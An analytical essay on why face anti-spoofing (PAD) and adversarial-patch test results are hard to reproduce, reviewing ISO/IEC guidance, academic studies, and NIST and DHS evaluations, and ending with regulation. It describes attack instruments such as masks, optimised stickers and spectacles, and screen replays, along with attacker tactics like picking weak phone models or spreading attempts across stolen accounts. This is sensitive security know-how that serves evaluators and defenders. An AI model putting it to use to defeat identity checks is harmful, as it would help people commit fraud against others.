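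Instruments also wear out. The standard's example is a fake finger, which lasts longer when made of silicone than of gelatine. A paper sticker can curl and a mask can stretch, so the hundredth presentation may test a slightly different object from the first. Placement varies too, because nobody can put a sticker in exactly the same position twice.

Tests of the FaceAdv stickers showed that pose matters a good deal, but expression, which is easier to overlook, can matter too. When one volunteer in the study by Zheng and colleagues changed from a neutral to a sad face, his or her similarity score with the sticker fell from 0.38 to 0.18. The change of expression alone accounts for most of that fall, since the score without a sticker also fell, from 0.83 to 0.66. Three levels of light changed the same volunteer's score with the sticker by only 0.02.

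Much darker conditions can have a far larger effect, which depends on the camera. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial PAD systems using photographs of 634 volunteers taken with three models of phone. In office light, one of the systems flagged almost none of the genuine faces as attacks. In near-darkness, it flagged 66% of those taken with an iPhone 14, 38% with a Google Pixel 7 and 4% with a Samsung Galaxy S22, so a laboratory that owned only the Samsung would have missed most of the problem.

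Across the nine systems, the study's statistical model estimates a typical BPCER (the share of genuine faces that PAD flags as attacks) of 1.4% in office light and 5.4% in low light. With an app that took the picture automatically, it was 2.8%, but this result is harder to compare because the light was also warmer and came from a different direction, and the app cropped faces differently on different phones. The test included no attacks, so it can't show whether PAD misses masks more or less often in low light.

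Results also depend on the operator's skill. ISO/IEC point out that a different tester may achieve a higher or lower rate with the same species, and that training could raise it. The product may also change. An update to a phone's operating system can alter how the camera processes a picture even if the face recognition software stays the same.

A laboratory can control part of each source, but has to record the rest:

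| Source | What a laboratory can fix | What it can only record |
|---|---|---|
| Making the instrument | Recipe, materials, printer | Differences between finished copies |
| Wear and ageing | Storage, maximum number of uses | Uses so far, visible damage |
| Placement on the face | A marked position | Remaining shifts and creases |
| Pose and distance | Seat, camera mount, distance | Small movements, expression |
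| Lighting | Lamps, brightness, colour, direction | Reflections from the instrument |
| Camera processing | Phone model, system version | Automatic exposure, focus and colour correction |
| Operator skill | Instructions, practice time | Individual technique, improvement during the test |
| Software changes | Version and settings of a local copy | Changes on a vendor's server, if the vendor discloses them |

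A test that uses only one phone in one room may be very repeatable, but its result may not hold for customers with other phones. For a product that people will use in many places, I would vary the most important conditions and report a result for each.

### The standard's warning

In the introduction to their standard on attack testing, ISO/IEC state that PAD error rates are "not necessarily reproducible by different test laboratories", mainly because nobody can draw a representative sample of attacks. In an ordinary accuracy test, a new group of volunteers should produce about the same error rate as the old one, but attack instruments have no comparable population to sample from. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC estimate that existing materials alone allow tens of thousands of attack instrument species. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still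 would not carry over to new materials.

Their second reason is that attackers don't cooperate. Ordinary tests can assume that people try to use the system correctly, but an attacker looks for its weak points, so the success rate depends heavily on what the tester knows. Third, laboratories often can't automate the test by replaying stored data, and even slight changes to hardware or software may make earlier measurements useless. Fourth, there is no natural level of quality for an artefact. ISO/IEC therefore consider it valid, at least in a security evaluation, to assume that the attacker always uses the best possible artefact.

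They also argue that comparisons between products depend on the application, using the earlier example of two systems and ten species. This seems to me a separate problem from reproducibility, because two laboratories could reproduce every rate in that example exactly and still disagree about which system is better.

### What a success rate can still show

ISO/IEC add that an error rate above 0% only proves that the instrument can succeed. Someone might conclude that laboratories should report whether each attack worked instead of publishing rates.

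A yes-or-no verdict has the same difficulty. According to *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018), the standard's 2017 edition recommends that testers count an instrument as successful after one observed success. In the current edition's two-phase procedure, the evaluator first tries each instrument and then extensively tests those that succeeded. In the procedure's strictest form, one success in each phase is enough.

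Suppose a mask works 2% of the time, and a laboratory presents it ten times in the first phase and, if it works at least once, 100 times in the second. The chance that the laboratory declares the mask successful is 16%. With 100 presentations in both phases, the chance is 75%. Two laboratories could thus disagree about whether the attack works only because they presented the mask a different number of times. A single success needs a bare-face control, just as a success rate does.

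A high success rate is more informative than a low one. If a team gets past the system in 120 of 150 attempts, it has shown that people with its masks and skills usually succeed. A real attacker could copy the method or improve on it, so the result is good evidence of a serious weakness, whatever another laboratory finds. A low rate is much weaker evidence of security, because a better tester might raise it.

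ISO/IEC 30107-3 notes that it takes few presentations to show that an attack works reliably. If a mask succeeds in ten out of ten independent presentations, the lower 95% confidence limit on its success rate is 74%. That limit applies to one mask under one set of conditions, but it may be enough for a buyer.

Comparisons within one laboratory can also be reproducible even when the rates are not. For example, suppose two laboratories test a new version of a vendor's software. One uses excellent masks and finds that the success rate falls from 40% to 20%. The other uses poorer masks and finds a fall from 10% to 5%. Both find that the new version halved the success rate. This works best when each laboratory uses the same instruments and wearers for both versions. It could fail if the update blocks one kind of mask but accepts another.

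I would trust a rate of 6% under a limit of 7% the least, because either chance or a change of operator could reverse the verdict. A difference as large as 2% versus 80% is much less likely to disappear.

### A camera on a rail

Researchers have tried to make physical tests easier to repeat, usually by removing one or more sources of variation. Zheng and colleagues used real people and real stickers to test PadvFace, their method for computing the stickers, but they controlled the movement. Volunteers turn their heads differently each time, so the researchers mounted the camera on a cross-shaped rail. The volunteer sat still 50 cm away while the camera moved 5 degrees to each side and 2 degrees up and down.

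Ten people took part. With each sticker, the researchers filmed a neutral face at three levels of light, then happy, sad and open-mouthed faces in normal light. They also filmed everyone without a sticker. They took about 35 frames from each video, for a total of 5,880 images from only about 168 separate videos.

The rail makes the camera's path repeatable, and the lighting and distance are easy to reproduce. The setup loses some realism, however, because moving only the camera doesn't change how light falls on the face, as turning the head would. The range of angles is also narrow, and the test did not include PAD.

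Zheng and colleagues reported similarity scores, which do not depend on a threshold, instead of success rates. Readers can use the scores to compare two stickers on the same model, but cannot tell from them how often the attack works. The average scores for the ten impersonation pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.46. The average would exceed a threshold of 0.20 for nine pairs, 0.30 for five, and 0.40 for two.

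The paper also contains what looks like an accidental test of repeatability. It reports obfuscation scores for the same version of PadvFace, with a neutral face in normal light, in two places. For the three volunteers who appear in both, the scores do not agree:

| Volunteer | Score in the comparison with an older method | Score in the tests of light and expression |
|---|---|---|
| 04 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
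| 07 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The average differs by 0.20, whereas PadvFace's average advantage over the older method, AdvHat, was only 0.07 across all ten volunteers. The main text does not explain the 0.20 difference, which could come from new stickers, another session, a different setting or a mistake in one of the tables. A team trying to repeat the experiment would not know which score to expect. PadvFace may still be better than AdvHat, since it scored at least as well for every volunteer in their direct comparison.

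### Simulated heads

In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) replace volunteers with a simulator. They object that nobody can compare results because every team uses its own printer, room and handful of people. The simulator builds a three-dimensional head from one photograph, adds a patch to its surface, and renders it at chosen angles and in chosen light.

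For each of the 200 faces in the test, the simulator produces 30 images with the head tilted up or down, 30 with it turned sideways, 20 with different lighting, and 108 with combinations of these changes, for a total of 37,600 images across all the faces. Anyone with the software and the same settings can generate the images again. But the test doesn't involve printing, wearing or photographing anything, and the researchers deliberately excluded printing errors.

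The paper that introduced Face3DAdv tested whether its simulation matched reality by 3D-printing optimised glasses for five volunteers, who all tried to impersonate the same person. The table compares Face3DAdv with an older method, GenAP, using CosFace as the recognition model. The simulated figures are for glasses optimised with full access to CosFace, and I assume the real glasses were too.

| Method | Test | Head tilted | Head turned | Light varied |
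|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAP | Simulated | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| GenAP | Real glasses | 42% | 54% | 58% |
| Face3DAdv | Simulated | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| Face3DAdv | Real glasses | 65% | 69% | 72% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the simulator approximates physical performance well. The simulated and physical results were in the same order, with Face3DAdv performing better and head tilt reducing both methods' success the most. But the simulated success rates were 22 to 41 percentage points too high. With five wearers and one target, some of that difference could be due to the choice of people.

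The simulation also did not show a difference between the methods that appeared in physical tests. When only the light varied, their simulated success rates were 98% and 99%, but with real glasses Face3DAdv led by almost 15 percentage points. When both methods succeed nearly every time in simulation, the results can't show which has more margin for the drop in success in physical tests. I would use such a simulator to choose which patterns to print, and then measure their success rates with people.

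### A fixed set of test images

RobFace, the test suite presented in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), replaces the whole attack with a fixed set of image files, so that developers can retest each new version of a model without computing new attacks. For glasses, Zhang and Sun generated about 100 altered versions of each of 6,000 pairs of photographs, some 600,000 in all. They then used an optimisation to select 2,334 of these on which several known models would score in line with their results against a much slower attack that searches for weaknesses in each model separately.

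A developer only has to run a model on the selected files, which is more than 200 times faster than the existing methods. Running the same model on the same files should give the same result in any laboratory. Across nine models, the results correlated with those of the slower attack at 0.90 for glasses and 0.99 for face masks drawn onto the pictures.

Two tests can be highly correlated and still give different rates. If one test gave three models 10%, 20% and 30% and the other gave them 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation would be perfect. Nine models is also a small sample. Even if the selection had used none of them, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.98. The slower attack is itself digital, so the agreement is not evidence about printed glasses on a person's face.

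A vendor could also train its model on the published files. Zhang and Sun therefore let the evaluator select a new subset with a secret random seed. This protects the test but makes it less repeatable, because another laboratory needs the seed to recreate the subset. The evaluator could disclose the seed after the test and use a new one next time.

### Faces on a laptop screen

In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka used photographs instead of live subjects. They showed pictures of 50 people on a laptop and filmed the screen with a phone for eight seconds each, once normally and once while a copper coil around the phone disturbed its electronics. The pictures come from an existing collection and the expressions never change, so other laboratories can present the same faces.

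The substitution is fairly reasonable for this purpose, because the attack acts on the camera and the study does not assess PAD. It would work poorly for testing masks, because a flat picture has no depth and the skin in it doesn't respond to the light in the room. A product with good PAD should also reject every face on a screen.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka defend the method by pointing out that most models made few errors on the undisturbed recordings. But they compared frames from the same eight-second clip of a still photograph, and such frames should match in almost any case. The low error rates are therefore weak evidence that live volunteers would have given the same results.

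They also report standard deviations over ten "runs". Each run is a random selection of 120 of the 240 frames already recorded in a clip, so nobody set up the equipment again. Under interference, the commercial system VeriLook failed to match 22% of the people, with a standard deviation of 0.0 because it failed on every frame of the affected clips and any selection of frames gives the same result. A new recording session might have affected more or fewer people.

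The researchers held the coil anywhere from directly on the phone to 3 cm away, and the main text and the supplement give slightly different signal frequencies. These differences may not matter much, but a team whose replication failed would have to check both.

### Stored images and live capture

Laboratories can also store the pictures from a real attack test and run them through other software later, as Ngan and colleagues did at NIST. Apart from any random steps in the software, the same file and version always give the same score, so an archive is the cleanest way to measure the effect of a software change. If the old version accepts 12 of 200 stored mask pictures and the new one accepts 30, the update must have caused the increase, because nothing else changed.

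An archive holds only what the original camera recorded. ISO/IEC note that products with PAD often have extra sensors, and that storing all their signals and replaying them in sync is generally impractical. A product that asks people to turn their head or blink needs a response that an archived photograph can't give. The attacker in an archived picture also can't move closer after a failed attempt. Testing on an archive leaves out the new product's own camera, which may cause most of the variation, as it did for the PAD system that failed on two phones in the dark.

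Archives can also mislead when an irrelevant feature of the pictures reveals the right answer, a bias that *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* warns about. If a laboratory photographed all its masks in one room and all its genuine users in another, software could separate the two groups by the wallpaper, and the result would be wrong even though it was perfectly repeatable. Vendors may also have trained on public archives, so Howard and colleagues recommend testing commercial products on new or carefully withheld pictures.

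### A study with three laboratories

A brief search found no published comparison in which several laboratories ran the same face PAD test on the same product. There may be one, but *s*(L) for such tests appears largely unknown.

Certification schemes try to limit differences between laboratories through common procedures. SBC's *Information About Evaluations* (2025), a testing laboratory's guide for vendors, explains that the laboratory follows the rules of the certification body, either FIDO or Android, which considers the laboratory's report when deciding whether to grant a certificate. Some differences remain. For instance, the FIDO Alliance lets laboratories choose some of the attack species, so two laboratories might test the same product with partly different attacks.

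A small study could show how much results differ between laboratories and why. Three laboratories would each get a copy of the product with identical hardware, software and settings, and load the same stored references for three target identities. They would pass the same six masks, two copies for each target, from one laboratory to the next.

Each laboratory recruits four wearers, who present every mask five times in each of two sessions on different days, in random order. That makes 120 presentations per session. At the end, the masks go back to the first laboratory for a third session with its original wearers. Without this third session, the third laboratory would have the most worn masks, and nobody could tell the laboratory's effect from the effect of wear. The whole study takes 840 presentations, or seven hours at 30 seconds each, plus bare-face controls.

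Howard and colleagues used a statistical model that can serve as a template. Adapted to this study, with *p* as the chance that a presentation succeeds, it becomes:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = average + laboratory + session + wearer + target face + mask copy.

The analysis estimates how much each term after the average varies. In the paper's own study, the variance was 2.46 between PAD systems and 1.13 between phones used with the same system. The paper describes the variation between phones as almost as large as that between vendors, which seems overstated because the variance was less than half as large. Still, a test with a single phone would have missed this variation.

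These invented results show how to read the first six sessions:

| Laboratory | Successes in session 1 | Successes in session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 120 (30%) | 38 of 120 (32%) |
| B | 37 of 120 (31%) | 14 of 120 (12%) |
| C | 66 of 120 (55%) | 68 of 120 (57%) |

Laboratory B has a problem with repeatability, since the same people and masks did much worse on the second day. Laboratories A and C each repeat their own results well but do not reproduce each other's. If all four wearers at C do better than nearly everyone at A, the cause is more likely the room, instructions or equipment than one talented wearer.

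The easiest next step is to run all the stored pictures through all three copies of the product. If the decisions agree, the software and settings are probably the same, and the results differ because of something that happened before the camera stored the picture. An operator from site A could then repeat a session at site C.

Three laboratories are enough to reveal a large disagreement but too few to measure how much laboratories usually disagree. Even if each laboratory's average were exact, the 95% interval for *s*(L) would run from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. Because the laboratories share masks, the comparison also leaves out differences in manufacture. In a second round, each laboratory would make its own masks from a common recipe. Any increase in the spread between laboratories would then be evidence of how much manufacture affects the results.

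### What another team needs to know

ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires much of the information that a second laboratory would need. The following list combines its requirements with some additions of mine, mainly the exact conditions of capture and the individual results:

- **Product:** hardware, software version, every setting and threshold, and what the testers knew about its PAD.
- **Aim and success rule:** impersonation or obfuscation, the parts of the system under test, and how the laboratory counted attempts and missing responses.
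- **References:** how the laboratory enrolled each person, the source and quality of the pictures, and whether the product updates them.
- **Instruments:** materials, preparation, source of the face data, effort, and any tailoring to a wearer or a product. For optimised patterns, this includes the model, settings and random seed.
- **Condition of the instruments:** how consistently the laboratory could make them, the number of presentations with each, and how many it discarded.
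- **People:** coded identities for wearers and targets, training, practice, and the results with bare faces.
- **Capture:** camera model and system version, distance, angles, expression, and the brightness, colour and direction of the light at the face.
- **Procedure:** the length and order of presentations, breaks between sessions, messages from the product, lockouts, and supervision.
- **Changes:** anything that the laboratory altered during the test in the way it made or presented the instruments.
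- **Results:** the outcome of every presentation, with scores where the product provides them, so that others can recalculate the rates.

A complete report of this kind would also help attackers, so ISO/IEC 30107-3 allows public summaries to omit sensitive details, such as a weakness of a particular product or the instructions for making an instrument. Readers may then be unable to repeat the test from the summary. The laboratory could give the full report and a few unused masks to the certification body, which could pass them to a second laboratory if someone disputes the result.

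## What official evaluations found and what a pass supports

A vendor's certificate covers only one product. Government programmes test many vendors' products with the same attacks, so their results also show how widely products differ. NIST ran such a test of presentation attack detection (PAD) software in 2023, and DHS ran two with volunteers and smartphones, in 2024 and 2025.

### NIST's archived images

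In the first two months of 2023, 45 developers sent NIST 82 prototype algorithms. Ngan and colleagues ran them on about 20,000 attack presentations and 21,000 bona fide ones from an archive that NIST does not share with developers. All nine types of attack appear in public sources, so developers could have prepared for them. Every algorithm checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion (obfuscation).

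The test covered only passive software, which checks a picture after someone has taken it. This software can't prompt a person to blink or use a depth sensor or infrared light. Ngan and colleagues give the example of a passport office that receives a portrait taken in a shop. The results are a poor guide to how well a phone with its own face sensors would perform.

NIST named only the three attack types that several developers' software detected well: flexible silicone masks, photographs on paper or a screen, and protective masks such as surgical ones. It identified the other six only by number. The table gives the best results for the types that had equal numbers of images in both tasks. The "missed" columns show the share of attacks missed when the software is allowed to flag 1% of genuine pictures. The "false alarms" columns show the share of genuine pictures flagged when it is allowed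 to miss 1% of attacks.

| Attack type | Images | Missed, impersonation | Missed, evasion | False alarms, impersonation | False alarms, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone mask (type 3) | 207 | 0% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 619 | 13% | 62% | 20.0% | 19.1% |
| Photograph or screen (type 8) | 1,417 | 0% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.6% | 5.2% |

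For type 4, the best evasion software missed nearly five times as many attacks as the best impersonation software, although NIST used the same images for both. Evasion had only 27 entries, compared with 82 for impersonation, which could explain some of the difference because the best of a smaller group will usually be worse. But cyberlink-002, the impersonation entry that missed 13%, was also tested on evasion, where every entry missed at least 62%. Its evasion function must therefore have missed most of the attacks that its impersonation function detected.

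The gap disappears at the stricter setting, where the best software had to flag about a fifth of genuine people in both tasks to miss only 1% of type 4 attacks. One entry, aware-001, had the best result in both. The difference between 13% and 62% therefore applies to one threshold and is not a general measure of how much harder evasion is to detect. A bank would struggle to use either setting against this attack.

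Ngan and colleagues suggest that developers may have aimed the two functions at different kinds of attack. In the evasion task, two entries flagged all 1,209 pictures of people in protective masks, but most people who wear a surgical mask are not hiding from a camera. A casino that treated each detection as an attack would stop many guests who were wearing a mask only because they had a cold.

Every algorithm performed worse when the view was zoomed in on a photograph or screen so that its edges and the attacker's hands were not visible. Some of the software had apparently learned to use fingers and frames as cues. An attacker can hold the screen closer to the camera, so this weakness matters more than the small percentages for the best entries suggest.

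Even the perfect scores need some caution. If the 207 silicone mask images were independent, zero misses would put the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate at 1.4%. The limit would be higher if several images showed the same mask. Some perfect scores could also be due to chance. If all 82 algorithms had a true miss rate of 1% on such images, about ten would still miss none.

No algorithm detected all the attack types, according to *What's Wrong With This Picture?*, NIST's summary for the public. When Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack and most types of evasion. Some algorithms did better with video than with stills, but for the impersonation task NIST had only 10 videos of silicone masks and 54 of photographs on screens. With 10 mask videos, one more missed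 attack would raise the miss rate by ten percentage points.

These results are for prototypes from early 2023. *NIST’s Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025), a set of slides from April 2025, describes a plan to restart the PAD test with new images in the second half of that year. NIST does not appear to have published results from a new round.

### Homeland Security's tests with phones

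In its 2024 Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, DHS tested systems that check people's identity online using a selfie. Six were active, meaning they interacted with the user in real time, and 15 were passive. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, volunteers tried the active systems live, while the passive ones received pictures that DHS had already collected.

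About 660 volunteers took part, and testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. DHS sorted the attacks into three classes. Facephi, one of the vendors, describes Class A as prints and still pictures on screens, Class B as paper masks and videos, and Class C as attacks that need special hardware and a large investment.

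The follow-up was the 2025 Rally, whose PAD results appeared in March 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives the counts in the right-hand column.

| | 2024 demonstration | 2025 Rally |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on false alarms (BPCER) | 3% | 5% |
| Active systems within it | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Passive systems within it | 9 of 15 | 8 of 12 |
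| Active systems within the limit on missed attacks (APCER) | 10 of 12 combinations with a phone for Class A, 6 of 12 for Classes B and C | 3 of 6 |
| Passive systems within the limit on missed attacks | 21 of 45 combinations | 1 of 12 |

In 2024, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system missed 88% of prints and screens, but the median miss rate was 2%. The active systems' false alarm rates for honest users ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%. These systems wrongly rejected 9% of volunteers aged 18 to 45 and 20% of older volunteers.

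Both kinds of error varied greatly between phones. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that one of the passive systems that stopped every attack kept false alarms below 3% on two Android phones but not on the iPhone 14. A bank can't choose its customers' phones, so it needs the results for each phone model as well as the average.

Only two of the 18 systems in the Rally met every threshold. Paravision's passive system missed 1.7% of attacks and flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Idemia's active system missed 3.3% of attacks and flagged 4.8% of genuine users. Both of Idemia's rates would have exceeded the previous year's 3% benchmarks, so "met all thresholds" is hard to interpret without the year. Idemia says its system caught every attack the year before, but the higher miss rate doesn't show that the product got worse, because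 the attacks may have become harder.

DHS leaves vendors' names out of its results, so readers can match a result to a vendor only if the vendor announces it. A company whose system missed 88% of photographs has no reason to do so, and vendors' announcements therefore give too favourable a picture of the market.

### Whether either programme tested disguises or optimised patterns

NIST tested obfuscation as a separate task, but measured only whether PAD detected the disguise. Both DHS programmes seem to have been about impersonation. The 2024 test assessed how well systems distinguish legitimate users from impersonation attempts, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T reveals liveness detection track details for remote ID validation assessment*. For the Rally, Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* quotes DHS on fraudsters who impersonate others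 with "high-resolution photographs, displays, face masks, and other techniques".

"Other techniques" could include optimised spectacles, but the published descriptions of the two DHS programmes don't mention patterns computed against a recognition model. One of NIST's six undisclosed attack types might be such a pattern, but a test of PAD alone can't show whether a recognition model resists it.

### From a pass to resistance in use

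People usually buy a tested product because they expect it to resist attacks in service. Written out, the inference is:

1. The product in service is the item that the laboratory tested.
2. People use it in the same conditions as in the test.
3. The laboratory's attack instruments are representative of those that attackers will use.
4. Attackers are no more skilled than the testers were.
5. The software and its settings have not changed since the test.
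6. Therefore the product will stop attacks in service about as often as it did in the test.

The conclusion can fail if any of the five premises is false. Contracts or configuration can make some premises true, but others depend on people whom neither the buyer nor the vendor controls. The conclusion is also subject to the uncertainty in the measured rate, which careful deployment cannot reduce.

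### The product and its surroundings

Both NIST and DHS tested PAD on its own, but a buyer installs it with a particular camera app, a face matcher, a document check and rules about repeated attempts, and the assembled product may behave quite differently. DHS analysed 3,024 combinations of PAD, face recognition and document checks. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and that fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC is the contractor whose laboratory does research for DHS, and it sells testing. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* quotes Arun Vemury, a DHS official, as saying that 5% of the combinations verified at least 90% of legitimate users.

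Errors with genuine users accumulate quickly. If three independent steps each accept 77% of them, only 46% get through.

An attack must get past every component of the system, so if presentation attack detection (PAD) misses 2% of a set of mask presentations, the complete system can accept at most 2% of them. A component's test result therefore remains useful after installation if the PAD version, its threshold and the images it receives are the same as in the test. A buyer can write the version and settings into the contract and ask the laboratory to confirm that they match its report.

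Keeping the conditions the same is harder. In Howard and colleagues' study of lighting and phones, the vendors had set nine PAD systems to flag 1% of genuine users. In office light, with a staff member helping, seven of the nine flagged less than 3% on every phone. The number of systems that did so fell to four with an app that took the picture automatically, and to one in near-darkness.

Those are all false alarms, which don't themselves let attackers through but can lead the operator to make the system less secure. At the typical rates that Howard and colleagues estimate, a service with 10,000 sign-ins a day, ten of them attacks, would have about 140 false alarms a day in office light and 540 in low light. Almost every complaint would come from an honest customer, and the operator would be under pressure to relax the PAD threshold. Howard and colleagues point out that the system would then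 also miss more attacks in good light.

An attacker can also choose the conditions. If one phone model makes masks harder to detect, a fraudster at home can buy that phone, so the average result across all phones no longer matters.

A better test would use the worst plausible light and report the result for the worst-performing phone. But users might have any of thousands of phone models, too many for a laboratory to test. The operator can instead narrow the service to fit the test, for example by refusing to take pictures in near-darkness or by accepting only phone models that the laboratory tested. Some honest users will then need another way to prove who they are, and that alternative must not be easier to attack than the camera.

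### The instruments and the attackers

The third premise is hard to support because, as ISO/IEC warn, no laboratory can draw a representative sample of attacks. The required attacks also change. The FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to its Level A and Level B attacks in August 2023, according to the revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). An earlier certificate may still be valid evidence about photographs and paper masks, but the rules did not require the laboratory to try a deepfake.

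Stopping expensive masks does not guarantee that a product will stop cheap photographs, so a test with difficult instruments does not necessarily cover the easy ones. Aware entered both an active and a passive system in the Rally. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the passive system stopped every Class C attack but failed the overall limit on missed attacks, so it must have missed simpler ones. The active system stopped every attack in Classes A and B.

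Going by these results, the company would have caught all three classes if it had run both systems and rejected anyone either one flagged. Each system flagged fewer than 5% of genuine users, so the two together would flag fewer than 10%.

A more modest claim covers only the attack species tested, without treating them as representative. Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking* reports that BixeLab, a testing laboratory, takes this view and interprets a result within the limits of the instruments, approach and implementation tested. This is right, but it gives the buyer less assurance than the broader conclusion would. Keeping the instruments secret recovers a little of that assurance, because a product that does well against species its vendor could not prepare for has shown some ability to generalise. This is why NIST did not name all its attack types.

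I would not treat a pass for impersonation as evidence about obfuscation, or the reverse, however many attack species the test covered. A product that stopped every impersonation attack in its evaluation may still fail to recognise a barred gambler wearing patterned spectacles, because that is an obfuscation attack and was not tested.

The premise about skill is the easiest to challenge. In the test described in iBeta's *Rank One PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023), testers used only "mid-level methods" and had 24 hours for each instrument, a limit that criminals don't face. *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, a 2022 survey, adds that people who attack an online identity check can work cheaply and in private, and that "repeated attempts can be made".

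Testers have some advantages, though. iBeta's subjects were willing to provide high-quality pictures of their faces, and the device indicated after each attempt whether it had detected a spoof. A thief without this help may do much worse in the same 24 hours. Real attackers could therefore do better or worse than a timed test suggests.

For the buyer of a face recognition system, the effort an attack takes matters as well as its success rate. If every target requires a new mask, each mask takes a day to make and 5% of masks work, an attacker needs an average of 20 days per success. That may be enough to protect a loyalty card but not a company's payroll. The calculation changes if someone works out a reliable method and sells it, because the customers need hardly any skill. The testers' skill should then be compared with that of the best attacker who is willing to share a method.

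Remote services are also exposed to attacks across many accounts. Someone with 1,000 stolen identities and an attack that works 1% of the time can expect ten successes by trying each account once. A limit of five attempts per account would not stop this. The operator would need to limit how many accounts one device or network can try.

Harder tests partly address the objection. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, iBeta's Level 3 uses custom-made, hyper-realistic masks, considers what attackers might know about the system, and relaxes the limits on time and money. Testers still have a time limit, and no test can rule out an attacker who is better than they are. A pass therefore shows only that the product resisted people with a particular amount of time, money and knowledge.

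### Updates and monitoring

Never updating the product is the simplest way to make the last premise true, but old software has drawbacks. One of Grother's slides compares recognition algorithms by the date developers sent them to NIST. At a threshold that lets in one stranger in a million, false rejections fell from 28% with the legacy algorithm to less than 0.2%. Grother recommends replacing algorithms regularly. Without updates, PAD software would also lack defences designed for new attack instruments.

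Products will change, and each change weakens the old result, even if it affects only the matching threshold or the camera app. The amount of retesting should be proportionate to the change. A laboratory can run every new version on its stored pictures within hours, but it also needs some new presentations with the original instruments, because stored pictures don't test the camera.

A small series can detect a large deterioration. Imagine that a mask succeeded 2% of the time before an update, and the laboratory orders a full retest if it succeeds at least four times in 50 new presentations. If nothing has changed, this false alarm will occur about 2% of the time. If the success rate has risen to 10%, the series will detect the rise about 75% of the time. With 150 presentations and a limit of eight successes, that figure is about 98%. (These figures assume independent presentations, so a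 laboratory with only a few masks would do worse.)

SAIC recommends testing before deployment and throughout operation, on data that vendors have never seen. It clearly has a commercial interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound, because a change after deployment can make a system worse without anyone noticing.

Monitoring in use can cover conditions that no laboratory anticipated. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 sign-ins and about 140 false alarms a day, suppose attacks rise from ten to 30 a day and PAD catches them all. Daily alarms then rise from about 150 to 170. Chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 12, so one day's figure is weak evidence of an increase. Over a week the excess is 140 alarms, far more than chance would produce. But if PAD misses the new attacks, the number of alarms does not rise, which is a serious weakness of this kind of monitoring.

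The operator therefore has to look for successful attacks in other evidence, such as fraud reports, one face that appears under many names, or one phone that opens many accounts. This evidence arrives late, but authorised testers can shorten the delay by periodically presenting known masks to the live service and recording the results exactly as in the original test. They would need their own accounts so that a successful attack harms nobody, and the staff who watch for alarms should not know when the tests will take place.

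Operators are less likely to notice successful obfuscation than successful impersonation, because evading a watchlist camera leaves no stolen account and no victim to complain. Planned tests in which enrolled volunteers walk past the camera with and without a disguise may be the only way for an operator to find out whether the disguise works.

Grother's slides also mention a planned NIST guideline to connect laboratory tests with tests of deployed systems. It would fill a gap, since most published rules deal with laboratory tests.

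### What current rules ask for

In the United States, the main official text is NIST's SP 800-63-4, *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which covers online identity checks and logins at federal agencies. NIST approved the volume on identity proofing and enrolment (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) on 30 May 2025 to replace the 2017 edition. For logins, the guidelines define three levels of assurance. According to a guide for agencies summarised in ID Tech Wire's *Data Cards* (2026), facial recognition at either of the upper two levels must include presentation attack detection (PAD). The guidelines also adopt a DHS finding from the 2024 demonstration that agencies should select document checks with error rates below 10%.

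A person logging in claims an identity, so this requirement concerns impersonation. An agency that buys a product with PAD still has to ask which attack species the laboratory used and on which phones, and it must keep that information up to date as the product changes.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no maximum error rate. The threats that providers must address where appropriate include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which would cover spectacles and patches optimised to fool face recognition. A provider that tested only with photographs and masks would struggle to show that it had addressed these attacks.

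The Act's list of high-risk systems includes remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be, such as phone unlocking and the office door with a badge reader. The people with most reason to attack a watchlist camera want to avoid recognition. Article 15 therefore applies mainly where obfuscation is the threat, and the DHS tests provide little evidence about obfuscation.

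The Act also requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, and it requires providers to monitor their systems once they are on the market. These duties were originally due to apply to biometric systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The amended text of the Act gives the binding date.
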